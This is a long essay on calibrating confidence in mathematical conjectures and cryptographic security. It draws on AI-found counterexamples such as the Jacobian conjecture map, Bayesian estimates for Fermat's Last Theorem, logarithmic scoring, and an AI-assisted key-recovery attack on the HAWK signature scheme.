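In 1946, Erdős proposed the unit-distance conjecture, that no arrangement of n points in the plane has substantially more pairs exactly 1 apart than a square grid with well-chosen spacing. The grid has about n^(1 + c/ln ln n) such pairs for some constant c, which grows a little faster than n. The main evidence was that nobody found a better arrangement in eighty years. Jiří Matoušek also proved that for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane, the maximum number of such pairs stays close to n ln n. But the best proved upper limit for the original problem, from 1984, was about n^(4/3), and Pavel Valtr had found a way of measuring distance for which some arrangements reach it. In May 2026, an AI model refuted the conjecture by producing arrangements with more unit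 distances than Erdős had thought possible. Hulick (2026), in *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails*, reported that the result was correct.

It is hard to tell how strongly people believed these four conjectures. Specialists mostly wrote about which cases they could prove, as they had with Fermat's Last Theorem, and people often first called a conjecture "widely believed" when it was refuted.

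### The Jacobian conjecture

Ott-Heinrich Keller asked in 1939 whether a polynomial map that stretches volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere always has a polynomial inverse. This factor is the map's Jacobian determinant, calculated from its partial derivatives. Tao (2026) explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the Jacobian conjecture amounts to the claim that if such a map is invertible near every point, it is invertible everywhere.

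On 19 July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample that Claude had found. It takes (x, y, z) to (P, Q, R), where

P = (1 + xy)^3·z + y^2·(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

Q = y + 3x(1 + xy)^2·z + 3xy^2·(4 + 3xy)

R = 2x − 3x^2·y − x^3·z.

At the point (0, 0, −1/4), the partial derivatives are as follows.

| | with respect to x | with respect to y | with respect to z |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Q | −3/4 | 1 | 0 |
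| R | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Expanding along the top row gives a determinant of

1 × ((−3/4) × 0 − 1 × 2) = −2.

Multiplying out the derivatives in general gives −2 at every other point as well, so the map meets Keller's condition. But it has no inverse, because it takes (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second of these inputs, xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, and

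P = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

Q = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

R = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

The conjecture is therefore false in three dimensions. It is also false in every higher dimension, since one can add variables to the counterexample and leave them unchanged, as *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) explains. It is true in one dimension, because the graph of a polynomial with a constant nonzero derivative is a straight line. The two-dimensional case is still open.

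The evidence for the conjecture had consisted mainly of special cases. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, lists the main ones, including the proven case of degree-2 maps in any number of dimensions. Gao also describes an early reason for caution, a map of the real plane that Sergey Pinchuk constructed in the 1990s. Its Jacobian determinant is never zero, yet it sends different points to the same point. Pinchuk's map did not settle Keller's question, because its determinant is not constant, but it showed that a map can be one-to-one near every point without being one-to-one overall.

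Mathematicians may not have been very confident in the conjecture. 观察者网's *87年的数学猜想被AI轻松推翻，意味着什么* (2026), a commentary written days after the refutation, says that the special cases had strengthened the intuition that the conjecture was true, so people looked for proofs instead of counterexamples, but it names nobody who held this belief. Arno van den Essen, who wrote the standard book on the subject, published an article in 1997 titled *To Believe or Not to Believe*, which suggests that specialists thought the conjecture might be either true or false.

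Tao's count of equations shows why a blind search would have been hopeless. The determinant of a map of degree 7 in three variables can have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant one, and all of them must vanish. The map's three polynomials have only 120 coefficients each, which leaves 360 to choose. If the equations behaved like unrelated conditions, no such map should exist. But this reasoning was plainly unreliable even before 2026, because it would also rule out well-known maps, such as the one that takes (x, y, z) to (x, y + x^7, z). The corresponding estimate for Fermat's equation had no known failures at exponents above 3.

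To explain geometrically why the counterexample works, Gao, following David Speyer, starts with a map that sends a point on a plane curve and a distance to the point reached by moving that distance along the tangent line. A typical point in the plane lies on several tangents, so several inputs map to it. The map is not locally invertible at the curve itself, but a change of variables sends those bad points to infinity and makes the determinant constant.

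*An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) shows that this counterexample could have been found without a machine. If a polynomial map is invertible, none of its coordinate polynomials can be a product of two simpler ones. Van den Essen therefore started with x + x^2·y + x^3·z, which has the factor x, and asked whether two other polynomials could complete it to a map with constant determinant. He made the simplest choice at each step and arrived at essentially Alpöge's map after a few pages of algebra. He already knew that a counterexample existed and what it looked like. Still, mathematicians had missed a counterexample this accessible for 87 years, so their failure to find one had been weak evidence for the conjecture.

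### Forecasts made in advance

The Riemann hypothesis gives a rare chance to compare a stated credence with the outcome. In 2023 Gowers gave it "at least a 90% chance" of being true, adding that he was very much a non-expert on it, and a proof in November 2026 showed that it is true. This is only slight evidence that he is well calibrated. The result had probability 0.9 if his 90% claims come true 90% of the time, and 0.7 if they come true only 70% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3.

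Experts had disagreed about the Riemann hypothesis. John Littlewood wrote in 1962 that he believed it was false. Andrew Odlyzko remained agnostic, even though he had calculated 175 million consecutive zeros far beyond the range of the complete checks and found none off the predicted line. Gowers suggests this was because Odlyzko's data showed that the zeta function settles into its long-run behavior very slowly, so even the region near the 10^20th zero may not represent what happens higher up. Gowers's colleague Aled Walker was most convinced by an argument for the hypothesis that relied on a proof, rather than numerical checks, that at least 40% of the zeros lie on the line. A natural function might have all its zeros on the line or have them scattered around it, but it is hard to imagine one with a large share exactly on the line and the rest off it.

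The prize problem for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of a viscous fluid, is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, where the solution breaks down. The usual expectation at first seems to have been that it stays smooth, but two results gave experts reason to doubt this. In 2013 Guo Luo and Thomas Hou reported a simulation in which a fluid without viscosity appeared to develop a singularity, and in 2014 Tao proved that a singularity does form in a modified version of the Navier–Stokes equations. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, formalized in Lean, that a singularity can form in finite time under the original equations. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the Lean check gives mathematicians confidence that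 the result is correct. An expert who expected smooth flow in 2005 was therefore wrong, but anyone who followed the work of 2013 and 2014 had good reason to be unsure before the proof appeared.

The official problem can also be settled by proving that a singularity forms in a fluid on which a smooth outside force acts, which is what OpenAI's proof does. So someone who had expected smoothness only when no force acts could still be right.

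The best polls concern P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, polled colleagues about it three times. In 2002, 61 of 100 respondents thought P and NP are different, 9 thought they are equal, and most of the rest had no opinion. The share who thought they are different rose to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. Among the 2019 respondents he counted as experts, it was 99%.

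The share of respondents who answer "different" doesn't measure how confident they are. If every respondent gave that answer a credence of only 0.6, the poll result would still be 100%. The respondents were also volunteers who talk to one another and read the same papers, so 99% agreement is much weaker evidence than a hundred independent judgments would be. No one can check the polls' accuracy until someone settles the question.

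The reasons behind the vote are more informative. Gowers quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that researchers have found fast algorithms for thousands of problems, and have found thousands of others, called NP-complete, for which a single fast algorithm would prove that P = NP. No problem is known to be on both lists, although some come very close. One NP-complete problem is to find a way to make all the logical conditions in a long list true. In the standard form of this problem, a fast algorithm can always satisfy about 7/8 of the conditions, and Johan Håstad proved that a fast algorithm guaranteed to satisfy any larger fraction, whenever all of them can be satisfied, would imply P = NP. The thousands of fast algorithms are not independent tests, since many of them use the same few ideas. But the evidence includes precise boundaries where the belief could have failed,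 which the special cases of the Jacobian conjecture did not provide.

### The October 2026 results

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is much larger than any collection of famous cases. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had given its model. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The paper classifies 78 of the results, or 21%, as counterexamples. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* instead counts 377 proofs, and reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers within days because of a misplaced minus sign.

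An open problem is often just a question, with no prevailing view about the answer. Even when someone called a statement a conjecture, specialists may have expected it to fail, in which case a counterexample confirmed what they believed. Jeff Kahn and Gil Kalai, for instance, remarked when they proposed their conjecture that it might be more sensible to conjecture the opposite, but their original statement turned out to be true. Calling a statement a conjecture therefore does not show how confident anyone was, so it does not follow that mathematicians' strong beliefs are wrong about a fifth of the time.

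The model also settled problems that suited it. The typical result took about three hours of ordinary computing, and refuting a false statement may take only one counterexample, while proving a true one may take a long theory. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 of the 4,000 problems, or 5%, were conjectures with counterexamples. The model would then have refuted 39% of these and obtained results on about 8% of the other 3,800. If instead 2,000 of the problems, or half, had counterexamples, it would have refuted about 4% of these and obtained results on about 15% of the rest. Both cases match the published totals of 78 refutations and 294 other results, so the totals alone cannot distinguish a 5% error rate from one of 50%.

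The 78 counterexamples make up a fifth of all the results, but if every one of them settled its problem completely, they make up a third of the roughly 234 full solutions. The 78 may also not include every refutation, because Leech and colleagues group general arguments that disprove a statement with general proofs.

These results would have been far more useful if specialists had recorded a credence for each of the 4,000 problems before the model started. The release would then have been the largest test of mathematical judgment anyone had run.

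### What the refuted conjectures lacked

The refuted conjectures in the table mostly rested on proofs of special cases, the absence of a known counterexample, and an intuition that the claim was natural. None followed from a broader theory that had itself survived many tests, and none had produced detailed numerical predictions that later calculations matched, as the Riemann hypothesis had for the statistics of the zeros and the distribution of primes.

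They also lacked a random model that pointed clearly their way. The Duffin–Schaeffer conjecture had one. It concerns which lists of permitted errors allow almost every number to have infinitely many good approximations by fractions, and it amounts to the claim that the answer is the same as if the approximations were nearly independent events. It turned out to be true. For two older refuted conjectures, Euler's on sums of powers and Mertens's on running totals, a random model had in fact predicted failure. (A running total of coin tosses goes beyond √N infinitely often.)

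Conjectures also differ in how much freedom they leave for building a counterexample. The bunkbed and Hedetniemi conjectures cover all finite networks, and a person can assemble a network from parts that are each designed to do one job. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of polynomial maps and arrangements of points. Gowers's argument that miracles need reasons gives little support to such conjectures, because a counterexample with 7,222 points would not be a miracle. The Riemann hypothesis concerns a single function that nobody can redesign. Fermat's Last Theorem is closer to the Riemann hypothesis, since only the four whole numbers in its equation can vary.

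Most of the refuted conjectures had a close variant that mathematicians already knew to be false. Examples are Hedetniemi's conjecture for graphs with one-way links, the bunkbed conjecture for graphs whose links can join more than two points, and the real version of the Jacobian conjecture, which Pinchuk disproved. But true conjectures have false variants too. Gowers mentions analogues of the Riemann hypothesis that fail, and Fermat's equation with unequal exponents has infinitely many solutions. A false variant is the strongest warning when nobody can explain why the original conjecture should be true when the variant is false.

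These comparisons rest on about ten cases, and on judgments made after the answers were known. Someone who looks for what a refuted conjecture lacked will always find something, so the list of warning signs isn't worth much unless it can predict which conjectures will fail next.

### Selection effects and a fair test

Famous cases make widely believed conjectures seem to fail more often than they do. A refutation makes more news than a proof of what everyone expected, especially when it fits into a social media post. Journalists are more drawn to the label "widely believed" after a surprise. There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because a false conjecture whose counterexamples are too hard to find stays open, and people who trust it still appear to be right.

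By 2026, mathematicians had accumulated decades' worth of conjectures that few people had seriously tried to refute, and AI suddenly made it easy to try. The search for a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture began when Akhil Mathew asked whether one could be found, and Alpöge passed the question to Claude. A burst of refutations in such a year comes from this backlog, so neither the number of refutations per year nor their share among new results measures how often a confident belief is wrong.

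A list fixed in advance avoids some of these problems. In 1998, Stephen Smale published 18 problems for the coming century. Mathematicians have since settled four for which the expected answer was reasonably clear. The Poincaré conjecture, the existence of the Lorenz attractor and the Riemann hypothesis came out as expected, but the Jacobian conjecture did not, if one counts it as expected to be true. One surprise in four cases is compatible with an underlying error rate from about 1% to 80%, so the list is too short to show much.

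A fair test would start with several hundred statements, drawn from published problem lists by a fixed rule so that nobody could leave out inconvenient ones. Each would need exact wording, preferably in a formal language, to avoid disputes like the one over forced fluids. Specialists would then record a dated probability that each statement is true, and a separate probability that someone will prove it. They would do this before discussing the list or seeing the results of any AI attempts.

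Testing high credences requires many statements. Suppose someone says 0.99 but is right only 95% of the time. In a set of 20 independent statements, there is a 36% chance that all are true and the overconfidence goes unnoticed. With 100 statements, the expected number of failures is five, rather than the one that 0.99 implies. The chance of seeing four or more is about 74%, against 2% for a person who really is right 99% of the time. Related statements should count as less than one each. For example, the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization are probably either both true or both false.

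Statements that stay open are the hardest problem. Suppose specialists give 100 conjectures a credence of 0.95, and after ten years 17 have turned out true, 3 false and 80 remain unsettled. The error rate among the settled ones is 15%, but the rate for the whole set could be anything from 3% to 83%. Waiting longer narrows this range slowly. Trying equally hard to prove and to refute each statement, which AI now makes practical, would help more, but it would not remove the bias, because one task may be harder than the other. The testers should publish the whole range along with the rate among settled cases, and report separately how the statements people had called nearly certain compare with those they had called merely likely.

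## How confident a mathematician should have been in 1992

Suppose a bookmaker in 1992 will buy or sell, at a single price, a ticket worth $1 if Fermat's Last Theorem is true. A person's fair price for the ticket equals their credence in the theorem only if the bookmaker can find out whether it is true. The two can differ if the bookmaker settles the bet when somebody proves or refutes the theorem and otherwise refunds the stake. For example, a person might have a credence of 0.95 and think mathematicians have a 50% chance of proving the theorem if it is true but only a 10% chance of finding a counterexample if it is false. Their fair price would then be 0.475/(0.475 + 0.005), or about 99 cents, rather than 95 cents. To avoid this discrepancy, we assume the bookmaker has an infallible source who reveals the answer the next morning.

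Real bets on mathematics can also mislead us about how confident the bettor is. Corfield quotes the philosopher Roger Rosenkrantz, who wrote in 1977 that it would be quite rational to bet on the twin prime conjecture at odds of 100 to 1, staking $100 against a return of $10,000. Anyone who gives the conjecture more than a 1% chance should take that bet, so taking it doesn't require great confidence. Corfield also remarks that Wiles would hardly have spent seven years on Fermat's theorem without great faith in it. But Wiles was trying to prove modularity, which number theorists wanted for its own sake, and a result that valuable can be worth attempting even when success is unlikely.

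### An accident or a hidden reason

A solution of Fermat's equation could have existed by chance or for a structural reason, such as an identity. By 1992 the theorem had been checked for exponents up to a million, so under the random model the probability of a chance solution was about 1 in 10^6,000,000. No similar calculation exists for a solution with a structural reason.

These possibilities need separate treatment because the same evidence can be overwhelming against one and weak against the other. Pólya once overlooked this kind of difference when discussing Neptune, which astronomers had found within one degree of where Newton's theory of gravitation placed it. He put the chance of this at 1 in 13,100 if the planet could be anywhere in the sky, and at 1 in 180 if it was on the ecliptic, the path that the known planets roughly follow. He saw that neither figure could be the probability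 of the discovery for an astronomer who already trusted Newton, and took this as a reason to avoid numbers. As Corfield recounts, the physicist Edwin Jaynes realized that the figures were likelihood ratios, each comparing Newton's theory with a different rival.

The million exponents checked for Fermat's theorem are very strong evidence against a solution that arises by chance, because such a solution should have a small exponent if one exists at all. They are much weaker evidence against a solution that arises from some underlying structure, since that could appear at any exponent.

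### Weighing the evidence with and without Ribet's theorem

The figures in this calculation are illustrative. A mathematician gives a 40% chance that some unnoticed connection links nth powers with sums of two nth powers at some exponent above 3. That is a serious doubt, but such connections do exist in related cases. One removes the expected solutions for cubes, and another creates solutions when the exponents differ. She gives any unnoticed connection an even chance of creating a solution, so the probability of a structured solution is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The record of refuted conjectures is little help in estimating this probability, because the random model had predicted that Euler's and Mertens's conjectures would fail.

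Accidents are negligible, so the odds on the theorem start at 4 to 1. Three pieces of evidence then change them.

| Evidence | Assumption | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Exponents up to a million | half of structured solutions would have appeared by then | 1/0.5 = 2 |
| Faltings's theorem | a third of structured solutions would belong to an infinite family at one exponent | 1/(2/3) = 1.5 |
| No proof yet | a true theorem had a 20% chance of a proof by 1992 | 0.8/1 = 0.8 |

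The odds become 4 × 2 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 9.6 to 1, a credence of 0.91.

Her colleague agrees with this but also knows Ribet's theorem. He gives modularity for semistable curves a credence of 0.9 and the soundness of Ribet's proof 0.99. A solution could exist only if at least one of them failed, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.109. His odds are therefore 1/0.109, or about 9.2, times hers, which makes them 88 to 1, a credence of 0.989.

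The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Without Ribet's theorem | With it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.989 |
| Start at 1 to 1 | 0.71 | 0.957 |
| Start at 19 to 1 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| Treat the checked exponents as worthless | 0.83 | 0.978 |
| Credence in modularity 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.950 |
| Credence in modularity 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.998 |
| Credence in Ribet's proof 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.981 |
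| Accidental solution 10^1,000,000 times likelier | 0.91 | 0.989 |

Without Ribet's theorem, the result depends mostly on the starting odds, which are the hardest figure to defend. The theorem makes the result depend less on those odds, and about equally on the credence in modularity. This is an improvement, because people had tested modularity in many ways, while the 40% for an unnoticed connection was little more than a guess. The most precise figure in the calculation contributes little, as the last row shows.

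### Evidence that overlaps

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if each ratio takes account of the evidence already used, and the ratio of 1.5 for Faltings's theorem may not. Perhaps every infinite family of solutions would have appeared at a small exponent, where computers and Kummer's methods had already excluded it. In that case Faltings's theorem adds nothing, and the first mathematician's odds fall from 9.6 to 6.4, a credence of 0.86.

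A shared assumption can inflate confidence far more when there are many pieces of evidence. Suppose someone lists five signs that Fermat's equation has no hidden structure, each three times as likely if the theorem is true as if it is false. Multiplying gives 3^5 = 243, which raises odds of 4 to 1 to 972 to 1, a probability of about 0.999. But suppose that one in five of the possible structures would leave no trace in any of the places people had looked. If the theorem were false because of such a structure, all five signs would still appear. The probability of seeing all five if the theorem is false is therefore at least 0.2, so the combined ratio can't exceed 5. That limits the odds to 20 to 1, a probability of about 0.95, however many signs of the same sort are added.

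Corfield notes that checking another 100 million zeros of the zeta function near those already checked would hardly have changed anyone's confidence in the Riemann hypothesis, while checking the same number around the 10^20th zero counted for a little more. He also points out that judging how similar two computer calculations are requires knowing the mathematics their algorithms share. In Fermat's case, independently written programs protected against programming mistakes, but they relied on related theory. An error in a shared criterion could have affected many irregular exponents at once, as the gaps in Kummer's criteria had affected 59 and 67.

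This problem also weakens the support from Ribet's theorem, but less, because the case for modularity came from curves and forms unrelated to Fermat's equation. The colleague used 0.9, his overall credence in modularity. He should have used the credence he would have given modularity, before learning of the link, if he had assumed that Fermat's equation had a structured solution. That credence could be lower, because if number theory held one large surprise, it might well hold others. If he puts it at 0.7, Ribet's theorem multiplies his odds by only 3.3, and his credence in Fermat's Last Theorem is 0.97. If, in addition, Faltings's theorem adds nothing, his credence is 0.95.

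A price of 95 to 99 cents therefore seems defensible for someone who knew Ribet's theorem, and about 85 to 90 cents for someone who did not. A specialist with good reasons to be more confident in the modularity conjecture could have paid somewhat more.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

These prices are compatible with Feynman's 10^-200, which covered only accidental solutions. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a general formula for treating such figures. They wrote about estimates of catastrophic risk, but it applies to any claim X that somebody supports with an argument. If A means that the argument is sound, then

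P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The argument gives only P(X | A), the probability of the event if the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The total probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate. If the catastrophe happened, a flaw in the argument would be a much more likely explanation than extraordinary bad luck.

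Now let X be a counterexample to Fermat's theorem and A the soundness of the random-model argument. With the mathematician's 40% for an unnoticed connection,

P(X) = 10^-200 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2,

to any number of decimal places that anyone could use. This is the figure her calculation started from. Someone who trusted the argument far more, and put both the chance of a flaw and the chance of a counterexample given a flaw at one in a thousand, would get one in a million. For the answer to stay near 10^-200, the product of those two chances would have to be that small too, and nobody has grounds for such trust in an argument about unnoticed connections.

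Ord and colleagues say an argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. The model is the obvious weak point in Feynman's estimate, but he also made a calculation error, using the wrong limits in his integral on the same page where he wrote down 10^-200. From studies of hospital drug charts, where 1–2% of doses were wrong, they guess that even careful people get about one simple calculation in a thousand wrong.

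The formula also applies to published proofs. In *Errors in Proofs*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport reports going through 51 reviews by George Bergman, a mathematician who read papers closely. He judged that a third of the papers contained an incorrect statement in a proof or result, though one reviewer's papers are not a random sample. The pseudonymous writer Gwern notes in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* that most flawed proofs seem to be of true claims, so P(not A) may be large while P(X | not A) stays small. If P(not A) were a third and P(X | not A) were 1%, the theorem would have only about a 0.3% chance of being false.

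Ord and colleagues argue that when an estimate is already extremely low, an unknown flaw is more likely to mean the true probability is higher than lower, because practically any other value is higher. They also argue that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt that any single argument leaves, because both would have to fail. In 1992 the random model and modularity were two such arguments. If the first had a 40% chance of failing and the second 11%, and the failures were independent, both would fail about 4% of the time.

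The psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander made a similar argument for general readers in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010). He points out that an argument with a 99% chance of being sound can reduce the probability of the claim it opposes by at most a factor of 100, however small a probability the argument itself gives. His worst example of overconfidence comes from an online discussion in which someone calculated that a living cell had 1 chance in 10^4,478,296 of assembling by accident, and gave the inverse as the odds that God had made it. The calculation leaves out evolution, which does not assemble cells in one random step. The random-model figure for Fermat's theorem in 1992 was even more extreme, and its conclusion was true, so the size of the exponent does not help to tell a good argument of this kind from a bad one.

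Very small probabilities can still be reasonable. Alexander gives the example of Bob, one of a billion players in a lottery. Even if someone has misunderstood how the lottery works, they have no reason to think the mistake favors Bob, so one in a billion remains a reasonable estimate of his chance of winning. Fermat's equation is different because a failure of independence could create solutions.

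### Whether anyone can be 99.99% sure that 53 is prime

People disagree about how far this caution should go, even for simple mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), who writes about rationality and AI, argues in *Infinite Certainty* that nobody should assign a probability of 1 to anything, including 2 + 2 = 4. He interprets a credence of 99.99% as a claim that one could make 10,000 independent statements with equal confidence and make about one error. He thinks this might be possible for statements as certain as 2 + 2 = 4, but not for ones like "53 is a prime number". A credence of 99.9999% would require a million statements, which would take about a year to say at one every 20 seconds for 16 hours a day.

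He had in mind a real online conversation from 2006, which Peter de Blanc posted under the same title, *Infinite Certainty*. One person agreed to pay another $100 if 7 was not prime, then accepted the same bet on 11, 13, 17 and so on, but turned down 27, 33, 39 and 49. After a dozen correct answers, he accepted 51, which is not prime because it equals 3 × 17.

The blogger Chris Hallquist replied in *Yes, Virginia, You Can Be 99.99% (Or More!) Certain That 53 Is Prime* (2013). If 53 were composite, it would have a prime factor no greater than its square root, which is less than 8. None of 2, 3, 5 and 7 divides it, so it is prime. Hallquist accepts that among 10,000 independent statements to which a well-calibrated person gives 99.99%, about one should be false, but argues that this doesn't mean the person could produce 9,999 more statements as secure as the first. The man who lost $100 had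 become careless, and his mistake about 51 is little evidence about his answer for 7. Hallquist credits the point to Stuart Armstrong.

Hallquist also uses an inconsistency that Yudkowsky had admitted in his own thinking. Yudkowsky said that a lottery device with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would alarm him much more than the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared. This implies that he put the chance of the collider destroying the world below one in a million. Yet he did not think he could make a million statements as secure as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once, which implies that he put the chance above one in a million.

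*Advancing Certainty* (2010), by the LessWrong contributor komponisto, goes further and argues that doubting a model requires reasons just as believing it does. If scientists once made confident mistakes, people should find and correct what went wrong, not simply lower every later estimate. Komponisto also thinks it is misleading to imagine a person making a million statements, because that brings in fatigue, and proposes imagining a computer that applies the same model to all the cases at once. A commenter objected that humans are error-prone, and that standard probability theory does not describe how such reasoners should allow for their own errors. A philosophical blog post, *Assessing the evidence differently*, draws the same distinction between an ideal reasoner, who should simply follow the evidence, and a fallible one, who must also weigh the chance of having misjudged it.

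Hallquist seems right about 53. The proof is short, and a person can repeat it, do it another way or look the number up, so few errors would get past all of these checks. Longer or more mechanical checks need more care. In a common test of whether a large number is prime, at least half of the possible trial values would expose a composite number, so the chance that a composite passes 167 independent random trials is below 10^-50. Cook (2010), in *Probability a number is prime*, asks whether such a figure is believable. It is believable for the trials themselves, but a bug in the program or a fault in the computer is far more likely. Commenters on *The dangers of zero and one* disagreed about whether, without moderately extensive testing, one could be 99.9% sure of even a four-line program that tries every possible divisor.

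Komponisto's demand for reasons does not justify Feynman's number either, because cubes and equations with unequal exponents gave specific reasons to doubt that powers are independent. Ribet's theorem also could not support odds of a million to one for someone whose credence in modularity was only 0.9 or 0.99.

### What a wrong credence costs

The logarithmic scoring rule puts a price on both kinds of mistake. When the answer comes in, each person pays a penalty of

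−log2(credence they gave to the correct answer),

measured in bits. Someone who said 0.5 pays one bit either way.

| Credence in the theorem | Penalty if true | Penalty if false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.152 | 3.3 |
| 0.97 | 0.044 | 5.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.0145 | 6.6 |
| 0.999999 | 0.0000014 | 19.9 |
| 1 − 10^-200 | about 10^-200 | 664 |
| 1 | 0 | infinite |

Exaggerating does not pay under this rule. If a fraction q of a person's statements are true and they give each a credence of p, their average penalty is

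−q × log2(p) − (1 − q) × log2(1 − p),

which is lowest when p = q.

The theorem was true, so Feynman's figure would have earned the best score in the table short of certainty. Compared with a credence of 0.99, it would have reduced the penalty by 0.0145 bits, but it would have added 658 bits if the theorem had been false. That improves the expected score only if fewer than about one in 45,000 such statements are false.

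Underconfidence also increases the penalty. If someone assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of 100 statements and 99 are true, the total penalty is 18.4 bits, compared with 8.1 for someone who assigned 0.99. If only 90 are true, the penalty is 67.7 bits for assigning 0.99 and 46.9 for assigning 0.9. Overconfidence adds about twice as many bits as underconfidence in this example, and there is no limit to how many it can add. With 99 of 100 true, assigning 0.999999 to every statement gives a penalty of 19.9 bits, slightly more than assigning 0.9, but assigning 1 − 10^-200 gives 664.

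In a comment to komponisto, *I’ve got to admit I disagree with a lot of Advancing Certainty*, Alexander proposed settling their disagreement with this kind of score. Both would give credences on questions like whether Canada is larger than the Mediterranean Sea, and he said they would need quite a few. Someone whose true error rate is one in 10,000 has a 37% chance of answering 10,000 such questions without a mistake, and would then score better by having claimed 0.999999 than by having claimed the accurate 0.9999.

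## Other claims that are hard to verify

A high credence in Fermat's Last Theorem was reasonable in 1992 partly because of the kind of claim it was. The statement was exact, and a single solution, which other mathematicians could have checked, would have refuted it. Competent people had looked and published what they found. The random model and the modularity conjecture rested on largely different assumptions. Nobody was choosing cases to mislead, since the exponents people checked were the smallest ones.

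People reason similarly about claims that meet only some of these conditions. Cryptography is the closest example. In practice nobody can prove that the schemes protecting the internet are secure, so users trust them mainly because experts have tried to break them and failed.

### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for showing that a message comes from its supposed sender. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most signature schemes now in use. It relies on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. HAWK takes a very simple lattice and disguises it with a transformation. The disguised lattice is public, and the transformation is the secret key.

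The US standards agency NIST was looking for new digital signature schemes, and its *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* shortlisted one called HAWK after 18 months of evaluation. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack on HAWK, which had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The AI model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who was not a lattice specialist, found the attack in about 60 hours, with usage costs of about $100,000.

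Cryptographers already knew that anyone who found a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice could attack the scheme, but not whether such a symmetry could be found. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, show that it can. The symmetry corresponds to a shortest vector, the smallest step between two points, in another lattice that is public. A method by Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, finds this vector by solving problems in only n/2 + 1 dimensions, where n is the number in the scheme's name. A method by Daan van Gent and Ludo Pulles then uses the symmetry to recover the key.

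| Version | Estimated cost of an attack before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

Anthropic describes this as cutting the key strength in half, although the exponents fall by 28% to 41%. The Hacker News (2026) reports an expected running time of three hours and 42 minutes on one 96-core server for HAWK-256, a small version. The attack is still far from practical against the larger versions. Doubling the key size would restore the intended security, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and the designers withdrew it.

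Unlike Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that HAWK was secure could mean more than one thing, and whether the attack refuted it depends on the meaning. Breaking HAWK-512 takes fewer than the roughly 2^150 operations previously claimed, but as far as anyone knows, still nobody can do it in practice. Ducas accordingly says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that HAWK was not completely broken.

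HAWK also had fewer separate lines of evidence than it seemed to. It came with a proof that anyone who could forge signatures could also solve an underlying lattice problem. *Summary of the HAWK attack*, a text written by Claude, explains that this proof remains correct despite the attack. The mistake was in the estimate of how hard the lattice problem is. The proof was reassuring only if that problem was hard, and people believed it was hard because nobody had solved it quickly, so the proof and the failed attacks were not independent reasons to trust HAWK.

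### What a failed search is worth

A failed search for an attack multiplies the odds that a scheme is sound by 1/(1 − f), where f is the chance that the reviewers would have found a flaw if there were one. The checked exponents raised the odds of Fermat's theorem in the same way. If the odds start at even, a failed search raises the probability that the scheme is sound to 0.91 when the reviewers would have caught nine flaws in ten, and to 0.67 when they would have caught only half.

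But f is usually a guess, and people tend to use the length of a search as a substitute for it. The attack on HAWK suggests that two years of expert review was weaker evidence than it looked. Still, Ducas counts three or four earlier attacks that came very close, and van Gent thinks only one modest step was missing. A human reached similar results later the same week. With a few more years, people might well have found the flaw without AI.

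Finding some flaws may take ideas that no one in a group of searchers has, and then repeating the search does not help. As an invented example, suppose a new scheme has a 50% chance of being sound, a 30% chance of having an ordinary flaw and a 20% chance of having a deep one. Experts find 90% of ordinary flaws and no deep ones. A stronger searcher then finds 80% of the flaws of each kind that the experts missed.

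| | Sound | Ordinary flaw | Deep flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any review | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After the experts fail | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| After the stronger searcher also fails | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

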